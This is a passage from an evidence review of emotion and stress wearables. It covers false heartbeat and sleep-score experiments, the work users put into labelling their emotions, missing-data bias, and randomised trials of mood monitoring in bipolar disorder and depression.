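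Attempts to reduce fear with false heartbeats have had mixed results. Valins and Ray showed people slides of snakes with a false heartbeat which implied that the snakes did not frighten them. *Cognitive desensitization and avoidance behavior* describes a partial replication that found no significant difference between groups on any measure of fear. It explains that participants apparently did not re-evaluate their fear in light of the heartbeat. Sun and colleagues describe a similar experiment in which the false heartbeat did make people less fearful of a live snake.

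The table shows five other experiments from Sun and colleagues' review.

| Participants and situation | Heartbeat feedback compared | What participants reported |
|---|---|---|
| 60 students anxious about speaking, giving three speeches | False: rising, falling or steady | No difference during the speech with feedback; afterwards, more anxiety with a rising beat than with the others |
| 120 people watching a recording of their own speech | False: rising or falling; none | Most embarrassment with a rising beat, least with a falling one |
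| 24 students anxious about dentists, watching a dental procedure | False: rising or falling | Less discomfort with a falling beat, but only among men |
| 54 students afraid of confined spaces, sitting in a small chamber | True; steady tones; none | Least fear afterwards with the true heartbeat |
| 19 people on a virtual-reality safari | True; 15% or 30% too fast or too slow | No overall difference in positive or negative feelings, though five single emotions changed |

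Sun and colleagues conclude that all 25 studies showed an effect on emotion, which is too favorable a reading of results like the last one. They rated only four of the studies as good quality. Most of the studies also lacked a group that received no feedback, so a difference between fast and slow heartbeats could mean that the fast one upset people, that the slow one calmed them, or both. The evidence is better for the fast heartbeat, because feedback that suggested strong arousal usually intensified whatever people were feeling, while feedback that suggested weak arousal had less consistent effects.

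False feedback may also affect how people judge other people's faces, but those results conflict too. In *Modulation of Emotional Appraisal by False Physiological Feedback during fMRI*, 11 people rated neutral faces as more emotionally intense when they heard a false heartbeat than when they heard their true one. *Somatosensory false feedback biases emotional ratings through interoceptive embodiment* found no average effect of false feedback on 40 participants' ratings of happy or unhappy faces.

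### People with insomnia and panic disorder

Wearers can't easily check a sleep score, just as they can't easily check a stress score. *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports* (2018) tested the effect of false sleep scores on 63 people with insomnia. They wore a watch that measured movement and displayed a made-up result for the night at their usual rising time. Researchers randomly assigned 31 people to a good result and 32 to a bad one. Participants reported their symptoms just before seeing the result, and again at noon, at three o'clock and in the evening.

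By evening, people who had seen a bad score felt 0.79 standard deviations less alert, and 0.55 standard deviations sleepier and more fatigued, than people who had seen a good one. Their performance on a computer test of vigilance differed by only 0.12 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The false scores therefore had a much clearer effect on how people judged their day than on how they performed. But with about 30 people per group, the uncertainty around the performance difference is roughly half a standard deviation either way, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. Everyone saw either a good or a bad score, so we can't tell how much of the difference between the groups came from discouragement and how much from encouragement.

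In *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022) ran a similar experiment with 54 healthy sleepers. They randomly gave each person a good or a poor sleep score and said it truly reflected their usual sleep. The poor score did not affect how active people's minds were before sleep, or how well they thought they slept. This may mean that a bad score doesn't bother healthy sleepers. But Robson and colleagues asked about bedtime and sleep, while the insomnia study found its effects in how people felt during the day, so we can't conclude that insomnia explains the different results.

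*Anxiety Induced by False Heart Rate Feedback in Patients with Panic Disorder* (Ehlers, Margraf and colleagues, 1988) compared 25 patients who had panic attacks with 25 healthy people who did not. Each person sat alone and heard a tone with every heartbeat for five minutes. The experimenter then secretly switched to a generated tone and, about a minute later, sped it up by 50 beats per minute over 30 seconds.

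Among those who believed the tone, the 19 patients became more anxious and the 16 healthy people did not. The patients' skin conductance also rose, while the healthy people's heart rate and blood pressure fell. One patient wrote of thinking, "Oh no, I'm going to have a heart attack". Another told the experimenter she had had a panic attack. The patients' anxiety had not changed while they listened to their true heartbeat, so hearing a heartbeat was not enough to cause the reaction.

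Ehlers and colleagues left out five patients and nine healthy people who noticed that the tone was wrong, so their results apply only to people who believed it. A racing heartbeat is also a more alarming signal than an orange bar on a watch, especially to someone who fears a heart attack. Even so, the false signal frightened people with panic disorder but only surprised healthy people, so tests on healthy volunteers can't establish that a stress alert is safe for patients. Yet 21 of the 25 studies in Sun and colleagues' review recruited mainly students.

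An eight-minute session, or a day with one false score, is also too short to show whether a patient learns to ignore bad readings or starts to dread them. *Does changing perceptions of sleep by incorporating sleep wearables improve insomnia?*, a trial protocol, warns that devices that compare users with the general population may add to anxiety about sleep. In some people this becomes a perfectionist pursuit of good sleep, known as orthosomnia.

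### Stress scores in daily life

People who use stress trackers often doubt their scores. For *Data Engagement Reconsidered*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2021) interviewed 17 users in China, 16 of them men. Most wore Huawei or Honor devices. One man's score stayed high even while he watched a film or sang karaoke with friends. Another wondered why his watch never showed the worry he felt whenever he thought about his mortgage. Such mismatches led others to distrust the system, and some stopped paying attention to it. Only one of the 17 understood that the score came from heart rate variability and measured a bodily state.

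Users also looked at the scores less often as the novelty faded. One user went from checking at least ten times a day to twice a day within two months. Users seldom looked when they were under real pressure, because they were busy dealing with its cause. They were more likely to notice an unusual colour or a sudden rise while playing with the watch.

The situations in these interviews differ from those in the experiments on deference, which may explain why the findings seem to conflict. Ding and colleagues' users noticed errors when they were sure how they felt, as most people are at karaoke. Participants in the EDA experiment judged feelings that were probably much less distinct. Someone who dismisses a high score during a party might believe one on a dull afternoon. Fifteen of the 17 users had also bought their devices mainly for other reasons, so they may have cared less about the scores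 than someone who buys a tracker because of anxiety.

A device can affect even people who ignore its scores, because they know it is monitoring them. One of the users in China said that he controlled his temper more because he felt monitored every day. Whether that is good for him depends on whether he was calmer or only hid his anger.

Feedback can also add to stress. *Anti-Anxiety Wearable* summarises a 2013 study of MoodWings, a butterfly-shaped wearable that responded to signals from the heart and skin. People liked it very much, but it made them measurably more stressed. Developers therefore can't rely on good reviews to show that a stress tracker calms its users.

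But alerts about arousal don't always backfire. *Biofeedback arrests sympathetic and behavioral effects in distracted driving* compared 24 drivers who got a visual warning when they were over-aroused with 23 who did not. A heat-sensing camera estimated arousal from perspiration around the nose. The study reports that heeding the warnings limited the effects of distraction on the drivers' bodies and their driving. A distracted driver can respond to a warning at once by concentrating on the road, whereas someone who gets a stress alert in a meeting may not be able to do anything useful about it.

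### How a score can seem to confirm itself

If a score influences how people say they feel, their answers can make the score look more accurate than it is. Suppose the teacher's watch registers high stress after a strong coffee. She would have rated her stress at three out of seven, but she sees the score, decides she must be tenser than she thought, and enters five. Her weekly chart then shows a high score and a high self-report for the same moment, so she trusts the watch more the next time. If the developer trains the model on her rating, the model learns to label her response to coffee as stress.

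Even a useless score could appear valid if users see it before rating their own feelings. Suppose a score is unrelated to a user's feelings, but she moves each rating 30% of the way from her own view towards the score. If the score and her own view vary equally, the correlation between the score and her ratings will be 0.3 ÷ √(0.7² + 0.3²), or about 0.39. A researcher who didn't know she had seen the score could mistake this for moderate accuracy.

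The Dutch student data suggest that the loop is usually much weaker. Reported stress and Garmin scores were almost unrelated, so the scores are unlikely to have pulled ratings much towards them. People need to see a score shortly before answering for it to sway them, and the users in Ding and colleagues' study seldom looked at theirs. A chatbot that opens with yesterday's stress data and then asks how the user is feeling meets that condition every time.

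Users can't always escape the loop by paying closer attention to their bodies, because expectations also affect what they notice. In *Effects of the Presentation of False Heart-Rate Feedback*, Phillips, Jones and colleagues (1999) gave people false feedback and tested how well they could detect their own heartbeats. On one common test, people given slow feedback did worse than those given fast feedback or none. On another, the feedback made no difference.

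In some people, the loop may also involve a bodily reaction. The panic patients' skin conductance rose after they heard a false heartbeat. If a false alert from a stress tracker had the same effect, the tracker's EDA sensor would record real arousal that the alert had caused. Developers can keep a score from swaying a self-report by asking for the report first, but that wouldn't prevent the bodily reaction.

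Self-reports can change scores too. Some Huawei watches ask users to complete a stress questionnaire before tracking starts. The man whose score stayed high at karaoke suspected that his answers had been too pessimistic. He filled it in again more cheerfully, and his stress scores fell a little. When a device uses a person's answers to set its scale, its scores may later match their self-reports partly because of those answers.

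### Reassurance and deception

A reassuring message about what people are feeling may help them. An experiment with 67 students who had to give a presentation tested this using EmotionCheck, a device that vibrates to imitate a heartbeat. According to Sun and colleagues, students who believed that a steady vibration of 60 beats per minute was their own heartbeat reported less anxiety than those who felt no vibration or felt their true heart rate. The same slow vibration without an explanation did not keep anxiety low, so the benefit seems to have depended on the false belief.

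Another experiment suggests that people don't always need to believe anything about the vibration. Some of the 52 participants felt a vibration 20% slower than their resting heart rate while they prepared a speech. Those participants reported less anxiety and had lower skin conductance than the others. Hamon, Ramadour and Frey (2018) note in *Exploring Biofeedback with a Tangible Interface Designed for Relaxation* that the participants did not know what the device was for. A slow rhythm might therefore calm people in a way that doesn't depend on belief, in which case designers could explain it honestly.

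The experiment most similar to a chatbot that states what a user feels used spoken comments. Researchers told some of 60 men waiting to give a speech that they were physically aroused and nervous, and others that they were calm and relaxed. Anxiety was highest in the men told they were nervous and lowest in those told they were calm. Sun and colleagues call this difference significant but report a p-value of 0.07, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Heart rate changed most in the men told they were calm. A reassuring chatbot might likewise make users report feeling better without calming their bodies.

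Accurate feedback can help some people without deceiving them. The students afraid of confined spaces were less afraid after hearing their true heartbeat. *Examining the effect of a wearable, anxiety detection technology* reports a pilot trial of the Anxiety Meter with autistic children, who may find it hard to notice their own anxiety. In stressful laboratory tasks, children who used it were more likely to start calming strategies, and their heart rates rose less than in the control group. Such children could gain a lot from correct alerts, but they may also be less able than others to recognise false ones.

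There is little evidence that accurate sensing itself produces these benefits. Kim, Whitmore and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Emotional Effects of Enhanced Interoception via Heartbeat-Synchronized Haptic Feedback*, gave 30 people true, false or no heartbeat vibrations during frightening and funny film clips. True feedback seemed to make the frightening clips less disturbing, but the effect was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In Hamon and colleagues' study of 36 volunteers, a breathing guide that followed the user's heart rate worked no better than one with a fixed rhythm. Dobbins and Fairclough, in *Wearable Sensors, Driving and the Visualization of Cardiovascular Stress During Everyday Life*, found that eight drivers had milder cardiovascular reactions to heavy traffic after exploring their own stress data, but could not separate the effect of seeing the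 data from that of thinking about their driving.

Some researchers want to use people's perceptions of themselves deliberately. Costa, Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Regulating Feelings During Interpersonal Conflicts by Changing Voice Self-perception*, altered how people heard their own voices to influence their emotions. They point out that many other ways of regulating emotion take conscious attention and effort, which is difficult during an argument. *On Being Told How We Feel* also suggests that future systems could exploit framing effects, although it warns about users who trust a device to unlock hidden parts of themselves.

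A user could reasonably agree to such a device if she knew that it might make her heartbeat feel slower than it was. But telling her might remove the benefit, as EmotionCheck's unexplained vibration suggests. If a company kept the deception secret, she couldn't weigh a calmer presentation against the risk of ignoring a heartbeat that really was too fast. Valins's result suggests that admitting the deception later may not undo its effects. In therapy, a patient who discovered the deception might stop trusting accurate readings, or the therapist who recommended the device.

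Describing a rise in EDA as "alert and engaged" is less clearly deceptive than faking a heartbeat, because the sensor data fit that description as well as they fit "stressed". But a designer who chooses the pleasant wording because it calms people is still presenting a guess as a measurement, and the guess will be wrong for some users in distress.

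## Records and interviews on the burden of labelling emotions

A tracker may label a rise in skin conductance "stressed" or "alert and engaged", but its developer can check the label only by asking wearers how they felt. Users of passive systems therefore still have to answer some questions, both during development and afterwards.

### Why passive systems still need labels

Developers need labels to train a model and again to fit it to each new user. About a third of the Dutch students had watch scores that tended to fall when they felt more stressed. Developers can tell whether a new user shows the same pattern only by collecting that user's ratings.

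That takes a lot of ratings. The uncertainty (standard error) of a user's slope is roughly the model's typical error divided by the product of the spread of her ratings and the square root of their number. The Dutch model's typical error was 22 points. If her stress ratings have a spread of about 1.2 points, 40 of them give an uncertainty of 22 ÷ (1.2 × √40), or about 2.9. A user whose watch score rises by 3 points for each point of felt stress would then be hard to distinguish from one whose score doesn't respond at all. With 340 ratings, the uncertainty falls to about 1.0, which is usually small enough to tell them apart.

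Labels also go out of date. When a user starts a new medicine, changes jobs or buys a new watch, the link between her pulse and her feelings may shift. Engineers call this drift. The developer then needs new ratings to check the model.

### What one schedule asks of a user

The Dutch students received four questionnaires a day for 85 days and another one each week for 12 weeks, 352 in total. Each had 18 to 21 items, so a student who answered everything would give between 6,336 and 7,392 answers.

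At the 3.4 to 4.4 seconds per item that Eisele and colleagues recorded, answering the whole schedule would take only six to nine hours, or about four to six minutes a day. The 352 interruptions are probably harder to put up with than the time spent answering.

All this work still leaves most of the sensor data unlabelled. A watch that calculates a score every three minutes for 15 waking hours a day produces 25,500 scores in 85 days, or 75 for each of the 340 daily questionnaires.

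### Experiments with more prompts and longer questionnaires

Designers can reduce the burden by sending fewer or shorter questionnaires. Eisele, Vachon and colleagues report how both choices affected students in a two-week experiment in *The effects of sampling frequency and questionnaire length on perceived burden*.

Compared with the 30-item questionnaire, the 60-item one raised students' ratings of burden by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale and lowered their ratings of their own attention by 0.24 points. It also reduced completion. For a woman with three prompts a day, the estimated chance of finishing a questionnaire fell from 89% with the short version to 84% with the long one. Sending six or nine prompts a day instead of three made no detectable difference to burden or completion, and no consistent difference to reported attention. But the only two students who dropped out during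 the two weeks had the heaviest schedule, nine long questionnaires a day, and both blamed the time it took.

In some questionnaires, the researchers also hid an attention check, an item that told students which answer to select. Students got it wrong in 19 of 528 cases, which was too few errors to show whether the heavier schedules made them careless.

Hasselhorn, Ottenstein and Lischetzke (2021), in *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden*, found nearly the opposite for felt burden. In their first experiment, which Ottenstein and colleagues used to study emotional clarity, students with nine prompts a day felt more burdened than those with three, though they didn't miss a larger share of the prompts. In a second experiment, 282 students answered either 33 or 82 items three times a day for two weeks, and the longer version didn't affect felt burden or completion.

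Differences in pay may explain part of the disagreement about prompt frequency. Students in Eisele and colleagues' study received vouchers worth 40 euros for three prompts a day and 80 euros for nine. Hasselhorn and colleagues paid both groups the same because the groups swapped schedules after the first week. The extra money may have made frequent prompts seem fair, a possibility Eisele and colleagues raise. They also describe an older trial with 91 chronic pain patients, in which frequent prompts again felt more burdensome but did not lower completion.

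The 82-item questionnaire did affect students' answers. Their mood ratings varied less from one prompt to the next and were less closely related to how outgoing they felt. Hasselhorn (2023), in *The Effects of Design Choices in Ambulatory Assessment Studies on Participant Burden*, found that response styles, which are habits such as preferring the middle of a scale whatever the question, had more influence on the longer version. More prompts a day, by contrast, did not increase careless answering.

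The 82-item version produced flatter labels, but a developer who monitored only completion and complaints would not have noticed. Cutting items therefore looks like a safer first step than cutting prompts. However, the evidence comes from paid students over one or two weeks, so it is a poor guide to what patients would tolerate for months.

### Completion over weeks and months

*Readdressing the Ongoing Challenge of Missing Data in Youth Ecological Momentary Assessment* (Drexl, 2025) pools results from 285 samples with 17,441 children and adolescents. On average, 67% of those invited agreed to take part, 97% of participants stayed until the end, and participants answered 72% of the prompts. Researchers therefore get labels for about 48% of the moments they set out to sample (67% × 72%). This figure is rough because the averages come from different sets of studies.

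These young people had much lighter schedules than the Dutch students. The median was four prompts a day for ten days, with 15 items per prompt, or 600 answers. Even so, fewer people agreed to take part in studies with longer questionnaires, with a predicted 61% of those invited accepting at 20 items and 53% at 40. Studies with more items also tended to be larger and may have recruited less personally, so length may not be what put people off. Completion rates were also about 0.8 percentage points lower with each later year of publication.

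Patients who monitor their mood for months give a better idea of what happens in treatment. *A Smartphone-Based Self-management Intervention for Individuals With Bipolar Disorder (LiveWell)* describes a smartphone programme with a daily check-in on medication, sleep, routine and wellness. The review *Performance of active and passive ambulatory assessment measures and mood monitoring* reports that users in the LiveWell trial completed 78% of check-ins in the first week, 64% in the fourth and 47% in the sixteenth. Only 15% of participants had left the trial by four months, so most of the missing check-ins came from people who were still enrolled, which shows that many labels can be lost even when few people drop out.

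Adherence has been higher in some other bipolar programmes and lower in others, and programme length doesn't explain the differences. *Pilot Testing in the Wild* cites one study with 88% adherence over three months and another with 42% over 12 weeks. *Mood Monitoring, Mood Tracking, and Ambulatory Assessment Interventions* lists a trial in which patients rated themselves on 72.6% of days over nine months. Staff in that trial followed the data as part of a clinical feedback loop. Patients may keep answering if they think someone is reading their answers, but these comparisons can't show this.

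Passive sensing also has an adherence problem. In *Predictors of adherence to electronic self-monitoring in patients with bipolar disorder*, 87 patients completed 74.6% of their daily ratings and 78.5% of their weekly ones, and wore a sensor ring for 79.5% of the expected time. The ring required no self-reports, but its record was hardly more complete than the ratings. Asking for ratings weekly instead of daily also made little difference to completion.

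People who keep answering prompts may put less effort into their answers. In *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, Stone, Schneider and colleagues (2026) present data from 706 American adults whose response times fell by 32% over a week, mostly within the first nine prompts. Practice could explain much of that drop. It explains less convincingly the results of another study they cite, in which the share of extremely fast answers rose from 3% to 8% over 49 prompts. In interviews after a study lasting many months, participants said they had coped with the burden by answering quickly, and their answers had become more neutral. Stone and colleagues chose their examples to show that quality can decline, and they say that it doesn't decline in every study.

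### What people say about labelling their emotions

Completion records show that people stop answering, but seldom show why. Eisele and colleagues asked students at the next prompt whether they had knowingly missed one, and obtained reasons for only 273 of 2,366 missed prompts. In 70% of those cases students said they had been unable to respond, in 14% that they had found the prompt disturbing, and in 7% that they had been too stressed. Kivelä and colleagues studied adults with suicidal thoughts. Of those who gave feedback, 66% had missed prompts because they were busy and 15% because the burden was too high, but 72% did not find the questionnaires burdensome.

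People who join a study that involves labelling their emotions have already accepted the idea. In *AnnoSense*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2025) surveyed 75 adults in India, about half of whom did not actively track or manage their emotions. They also interviewed 32 people and held three group discussions with 12 mental health professionals. Of the 75 adults surveyed, 47 said they would not like to label their emotions daily. Twenty-seven found daily labelling difficult and 19 found it easy. The sample was young, educated and recruited through social media and an institute's email list, so other groups may be more or less reluctant.

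Even willing users may not answer badly timed prompts. One man who used an emotion-logging app said that it often notified him just as he began work. He was happy to use the technology but often didn't respond. His case shows that a person can be still because he is concentrating, but some designers send prompts when the phone's owner isn't moving, assuming that a still person is free.

Other people don't know what to write. In the *AnnoSense* survey, 44% reported difficulty telling similar emotions apart, such as sadness and disappointment. Interviewees found mixed emotions, such as anxiety with fear or frustration with anger, especially hard to name. The professionals had seen the same difficulty in their patients, and one psychologist said that therapists have to teach people the vocabulary. If an app offers such a user six words, the label they choose may depend more on the list than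 on what they feel.

Letting people choose several words helps only partly. In *Scales, Reflections, and Conversations*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave 33 adults an app with a quick rating scale, a written reflection and a chatbot. One participant selected "energetic" and "excited". She wrote that she had been stuck on a problem until a talk with a friend helped her see how to solve it. Another selected only "depressed", then described a fight with her husband, exhaustion and a puffy face. A model trained on the quick labels would have no information about the order of events in the first case or the fight in the second.

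Researchers also collect written descriptions in the laboratory. *AnnoSense* lists EEVR, a dataset for which people watched virtual-reality clips and labelled their emotions with standard scales and their own words. The researcher knows which clip those words refer to, whereas in daily life a user may be describing the last five minutes or a quarrel that began two days ago.

Stigma makes some people reluctant to record bad moods. Interviewees in *AnnoSense* said that emotions made them feel weak, or that tracking was for people with mental disorders. But the survey doesn't show that people are more reluctant to label negative emotions than positive ones. 25 people said they would label a negative emotion while going through one, and 14 said they wouldn't. For a positive emotion, 21 said yes and 20 said no. Nearly half left each question blank, so these numbers are weak evidence either way.

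Some people are more sensitive about revealing the reason for a feeling than its name. One participant in *Scales, Reflections, and Conversations* mostly logged sadness, depression or anxiety. He didn't mind revealing those words, but worried that someone might learn why he felt that way. Developers want those reasons because they make a label easier to interpret.

### How missing answers can hide distress

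Missed prompts do little harm if people miss them at random, but if people skip them when they feel worst, the remaining labels make them look better than they are. In the invented example below, a user receives 100 prompts, 20 of them when she feels bad. She answers 40% of those 20 and 80% of the rest.

| | Ordinary moments | Bad moments | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent | 80 | 20 | 100 |
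| Prompts answered | 64 | 8 | 72 |
| Distress (0–10) | 2 | 8 | 3.2 on average |
| Share of the labels | 89% | 11% | 100% |

Bad moments make up 20% of her prompts but only 11% of her labels, so her average distress is 2.7 in the labels instead of 3.2 across all prompts. Her completion rate of 72% would not raise concern, because it equals the average in Drexl's review. A model that never detected distress would also seem more accurate when tested on her labels (89%) than on all her prompts (80%).

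The bias would also make a decline look smaller. If the number of bad moments doubled to 40, she would answer 48 ordinary prompts and 16 bad ones. The true share of bad moments would have risen from 20% to 40%, but the share among her labels would rise only from 11% to 25%. Her completion rate would drop to 64%, so the increase in missed prompts would be a partial sign of the decline.

A statistician who knew the response rates for bad and ordinary moments could correct the labels by counting each answered bad moment twice as heavily as each answered ordinary one. But she can't calculate those rates without knowing how the user felt when they skipped a prompt.

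Most researchers get around this by using the previous answer as a stand-in. King, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Receptivity and Affect Using Machine Learning*, cite a study of 261 people who were less likely to answer a prompt if they had reported stress or negative feelings at the previous one. That supports the pattern in the example. *Evaluation of Pressing Issues in Ecological Momentary Assessment* gives a plausible reason, which is that people won't stop to answer during a marital dispute. But it also mentions sport, and people who ignore a prompt during a football match may be enjoying themselves.

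Other studies did not find this pattern. In *Temporal Dynamics of Internal vs External Entrapment in Suicidal Ideation*, adults starting psychotherapy in Germany answered 85% of prompts over a week, and their earlier suicidal thoughts did not predict which ones they missed. Based on the published standard error, a one-unit rise in such thoughts changed the odds of a missed answer by at most about 10% in either direction. *A Novel Experience Sampling Method Tool Integrating Momentary Assessments of Cognitive Biases* found that missed answers increased as the study went on but were not related to participants' depression or anxiety levels.

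These null results can't exclude the most worrying case, in which someone's mood collapses after she answers one prompt and she ignores the next, because her last recorded answer would look normal. All the German patients also answered at least half of their prompts, so the study provides little evidence about people who mostly stop responding. Larger reviews haven't settled the question either. Drexl could not pool results on symptom severity because only nine of the 285 samples had usable figures.

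In *Scales, Reflections, and Conversations*, 33 participants chose their own four prompt times and could also add an entry whenever they liked. They answered only 16.5% of the scheduled prompts but started 359 entries themselves. The self-started entries were negative more often (38.4%) than the scheduled ones (27.4%). These percentages imply that about 138 of the roughly 178 negative entries would have been missing if the app had accepted only scheduled answers.

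This could mean that scheduled prompts miss distress, or that self-started entries exaggerate it because people open an app when they have something to complain about. Nobody recorded how participants felt at the 738 prompts they ignored. The evidence suggests that some people skip prompts when they feel bad, but not that most patients do. A developer who assumes that missing answers are harmless is still taking a risk, especially with an app meant to detect the worst moments.

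### Ways to ask for less

Designers can send fewer or shorter questionnaires. Experiments support shorter ones more strongly, but the dropped questions could have helped explain the rating. A single stress item takes four seconds to answer and can't show whether the user meant fear, overwork or caffeine. Sending fewer questionnaires leaves longer gaps in which a bad hour can go unrecorded, though that may not matter much for some patients. *AnnoSense* recommends adjusting the schedule to the condition, since depression often doesn't change much from day to day.

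Sensors can help choose when to prompt people. King and colleagues cite a study in which a model that picked receptive moments raised response rates to messages by more than 38% compared with a fixed schedule. In their own analysis, they used ten days of data from 45 healthy adults who had received prompts at random times. They estimated that reported negative feelings would be 0.29 standard deviations lower if a model chose the moments when people were likely to answer, apparently because people were more receptive when they felt good. This estimate is shaky because the researchers inferred the mood at missed prompts from sensor data, and such models usually perform poorly. But if they are right, choosing receptive moments would raise the response rate while producing fewer labels for distress.

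If an app asks for a rating only when its sensors detect signs of stress, the developer can learn how many alerts were wrong but not how many stressful periods the app missed, because the app didn't ask about those. A few prompts at random times would provide that information, but they would also bring back some of the interruptions that the sensors were supposed to prevent.

Chatbots let people explain a feeling in their own words and can ask follow-up questions. In *Scales, Reflections, and Conversations*, however, people used the chatbot for only 20 of 505 entries (4%) and the quick scale for 86%. The chatbot's true share may be higher, because a fault lost some chatbot data from four participants. Some participants liked the chatbot's guidance, while others avoided it because they had privacy concerns, didn't need it or were uncomfortable talking to a machine. Participants didn't report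 detectably more distinct feelings with the chatbot than with the quick scale, but they described causes and changes more richly. People who had more trouble identifying their feelings used the quick scale slightly less, which suggests that longer formats are worth offering.

A developer could also have a language model assign emotions to what people write, so that users never rate anything. In that study, the model would have had nothing to read for the 86% of entries made with the quick scale. Even with text, the model's label is an outsider's judgement. It might label the entry "angry" when the woman herself chose "depressed" after a fight with her husband, and a developer who trained on that label would be replacing her account with a guess. Such guesses can also be less accurate for some groups, as Dorn and colleagues found in their audit of tweets. Language models may still save work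 by sorting long entries or suggesting a word for the user to accept or change. But people tend to defer to a machine's description of their feelings, so a suggested word can influence their answer.

*AnnoSense* combines many of these ideas in 15 guidelines, including adjustable prompt times and a choice between scales and free text. Singh and colleagues had 25 specialists in emotion AI assess the guidelines for clarity, usefulness and adaptability, but this did not test whether users label more or better. Several of the guidelines would also add to the burden, because they involve training sessions, a detailed personal history and, for some patients, reports from relatives. Users who have no time for four questions a day may not have time for these either.

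## Clinical trials and field tests of monitoring

Rating one's mood every day for months is a lot of work, and randomised trials test whether it helps patients, does nothing or makes them worse. These trials assign patients at random to monitor their mood or not, then compare the groups' symptoms. Most have involved people with unipolar depression or bipolar disorder. People with bipolar disorder have episodes of mania, a state of abnormally high energy and elated or irritable mood, and usually episodes of depression too.

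### Eight trials combined

A meta-analysis from January 2026, *Mood Monitoring, Mood Tracking, and Ambulatory Assessment Interventions*, pools eight randomised trials with 1,230 participants. It included only trials in which participants rated their symptoms at least weekly for at least three months.

The trials used different symptom scales, so the meta-analysis reports the results as standardised mean differences. A standardised mean difference is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If patients who monitor their mood average 9 points on a depression scale, other patients average 10, and the standard deviation is 6, the standardised mean difference is (9 − 10) ÷ 6, or about −0.17. A negative number means fewer symptoms with monitoring.

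| Symptoms | Comparisons | People | Standardised difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mania | 6 | 873 | −0.16 | −0.34 to 0.01 |
| Depression in bipolar disorder | 6 | 873 | −0.08 | −0.31 to 0.15 |
| Unipolar depression, 6 months | 2 | 268 | −0.21 | −0.54 to 0.12 |
| Unipolar depression, 12 months | 2 | 262 | −0.25 | −0.49 to 0.00 |

All four intervals reach zero, so monitoring may have had no effect on any of these symptoms. But the intervals make a large average harm unlikely. On the scale in the example, the interval for bipolar depression runs from 1.9 points better to 0.9 points worse.

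The abstract gives the result for mania as 0.16, without the minus sign, which puts it outside its own interval. It also prints P = .02, which would normally indicate a significant effect, beside the result for bipolar depression, but the interval for that result includes zero and implies a P value of about 0.5.

The 0.02 probably comes from a test of whether the trials disagreed. In the meta-analysis, 63% of the variation between the six results on bipolar depression exceeds what chance would produce. For six results, that corresponds to a test statistic of 5 ÷ (1 − 0.63), or 13.5, and a P value of 0.02. If so, the trials did disagree, and −0.08 is an average over programmes that may have had different effects.

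The apparent benefit in unipolar depression may be overstated. It comes from only two trials. The meta-analysis rates their overall risk of bias as low but rates both as high risk for blinding of the outcome assessment, so knowing a patient's group could have influenced the symptom scores. The reviewers couldn't include a third trial, which found no change in depressive symptoms, because they lacked the necessary data.

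### The Danish phone trials

Four of the eight trials, all from overlapping research teams in Denmark, tested a smartphone system called MONARCA and its successor, Monsenso. Patients rated their mood, sleep, activity and personal warning signs every day, and the phone collected some data passively. A nurse reviewed the data and contacted patients who seemed to be getting worse.

*Daily electronic self-monitoring in bipolar disorder using smartphones* (Faurholt-Jepsen, Frost and colleagues, 2015) reports the MONARCA I trial, which randomly assigned 78 patients with bipolar disorder to use the monitoring system or to use a smartphone as usual for six months. The monitoring group scored 2.02 points higher on the clinician-rated Hamilton scale, where higher scores mean more severe depression (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 4.17). The difference was not statistically significant, but the interval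 includes a worsening of four points in patients who had all started at 17 or below. In some subgroups, patients who used the system had significantly more depressive symptoms and fewer manic ones.

*The effect of smartphone-based monitoring on illness activity in bipolar disorder* (Faurholt-Jepsen, Frost and colleagues, 2019) reports the results of the MONARCA II trial, which followed 129 patients for nine months. As in the first trial, depression scores were higher with monitoring, but the difference was smaller, at 0.61 points (−0.77 to 2.00). Secondary analyses again showed a higher risk of depressive episodes and a lower risk of manic ones. The precision-weighted average of the two trials is about 1.0 point more depression with monitoring, with an interval from roughly −0.1 to 2.2. If the system did worsen depression, the average effect was probably small.

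The researchers took the possibility seriously. *Reducing the rate and duration of Re-ADMISsions*, the protocol for their next two trials, calls for ways to reduce rumination and negative processing bias (a tendency to favour negative information). A daily question about mood could plausibly increase both. The protocol also notes, less worryingly, that psychological treatments for bipolar disorder generally do more for mania than for depression. That could explain why depression didn't improve, but not why it might get worse.

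The next bipolar trial, reported in *Reducing the rate of psychiatric re-admissions in bipolar disorder*, did not repeat the pattern. Monitoring did not reduce readmissions or change depressive symptoms, but patients in the monitoring group had more manic symptoms and less rumination. Because the effect on mania reversed, chance may explain much of the earlier pattern. However, this trial is weak evidence either way, since 53% of its control group dropped out, compared with 22% of the monitoring group.

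Patients in these trials often felt better off even when their symptoms hadn't improved. The monitored patients reported less stress in both MONARCA II and the readmission trial, and a higher quality of life in MONARCA II. They knew which group they were in and that a nurse was following their data, and either could have reassured them. The system may also have helped with things that symptom scales don't measure, such as confidence in managing the illness.

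The remaining Danish trial enrolled 120 patients with unipolar depression around the time they left hospital. In *The effect of smartphone-based monitoring and treatment*, Tønning, Faurholt-Jepsen and colleagues (2021) found no effect on readmission, clinician-rated depression or everyday functioning. Of the three depression trials in the meta-analysis, only this one reported adverse effects. Three participants found the monitoring stressful and one found it unhelpful. The published percentages imply a monitoring group of 59, so about 5% found it stressful.

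### What came with the monitoring

None of the eight trials compared plain mood monitoring with no monitoring. Each programme included something else that could help patients.

| Programme | People | What came with the monitoring | Effect on symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONARCA I | 78, bipolar | Nurse, graphs of ratings | None significant; trend towards more depression |
| MONARCA II | 129, bipolar | Nurse, graphs | None significant |
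| Monsenso after hospital | 98, bipolar | Nurse, graphs | No difference in depression; more mania |
| MoodSwings website | 304, bipolar | Relapse planning, goals, CBT tools in one version | Less depression than with a discussion forum alone |
| LiveWell | 205, bipolar | Coaching, planning for warning signs | Less severe depression; fewer relapses only in low-risk patients |
| Automated phone calls | 204, depression | Self-management advice matched to symptoms | 2.5 points less depression at six months |
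| Monsenso after hospital | 120, depression | Nurse, graphs, CBT modules | No change |
| eCare for Moods | 103, depression | Care manager, CBT modules, discussion group | Less depression at two years |

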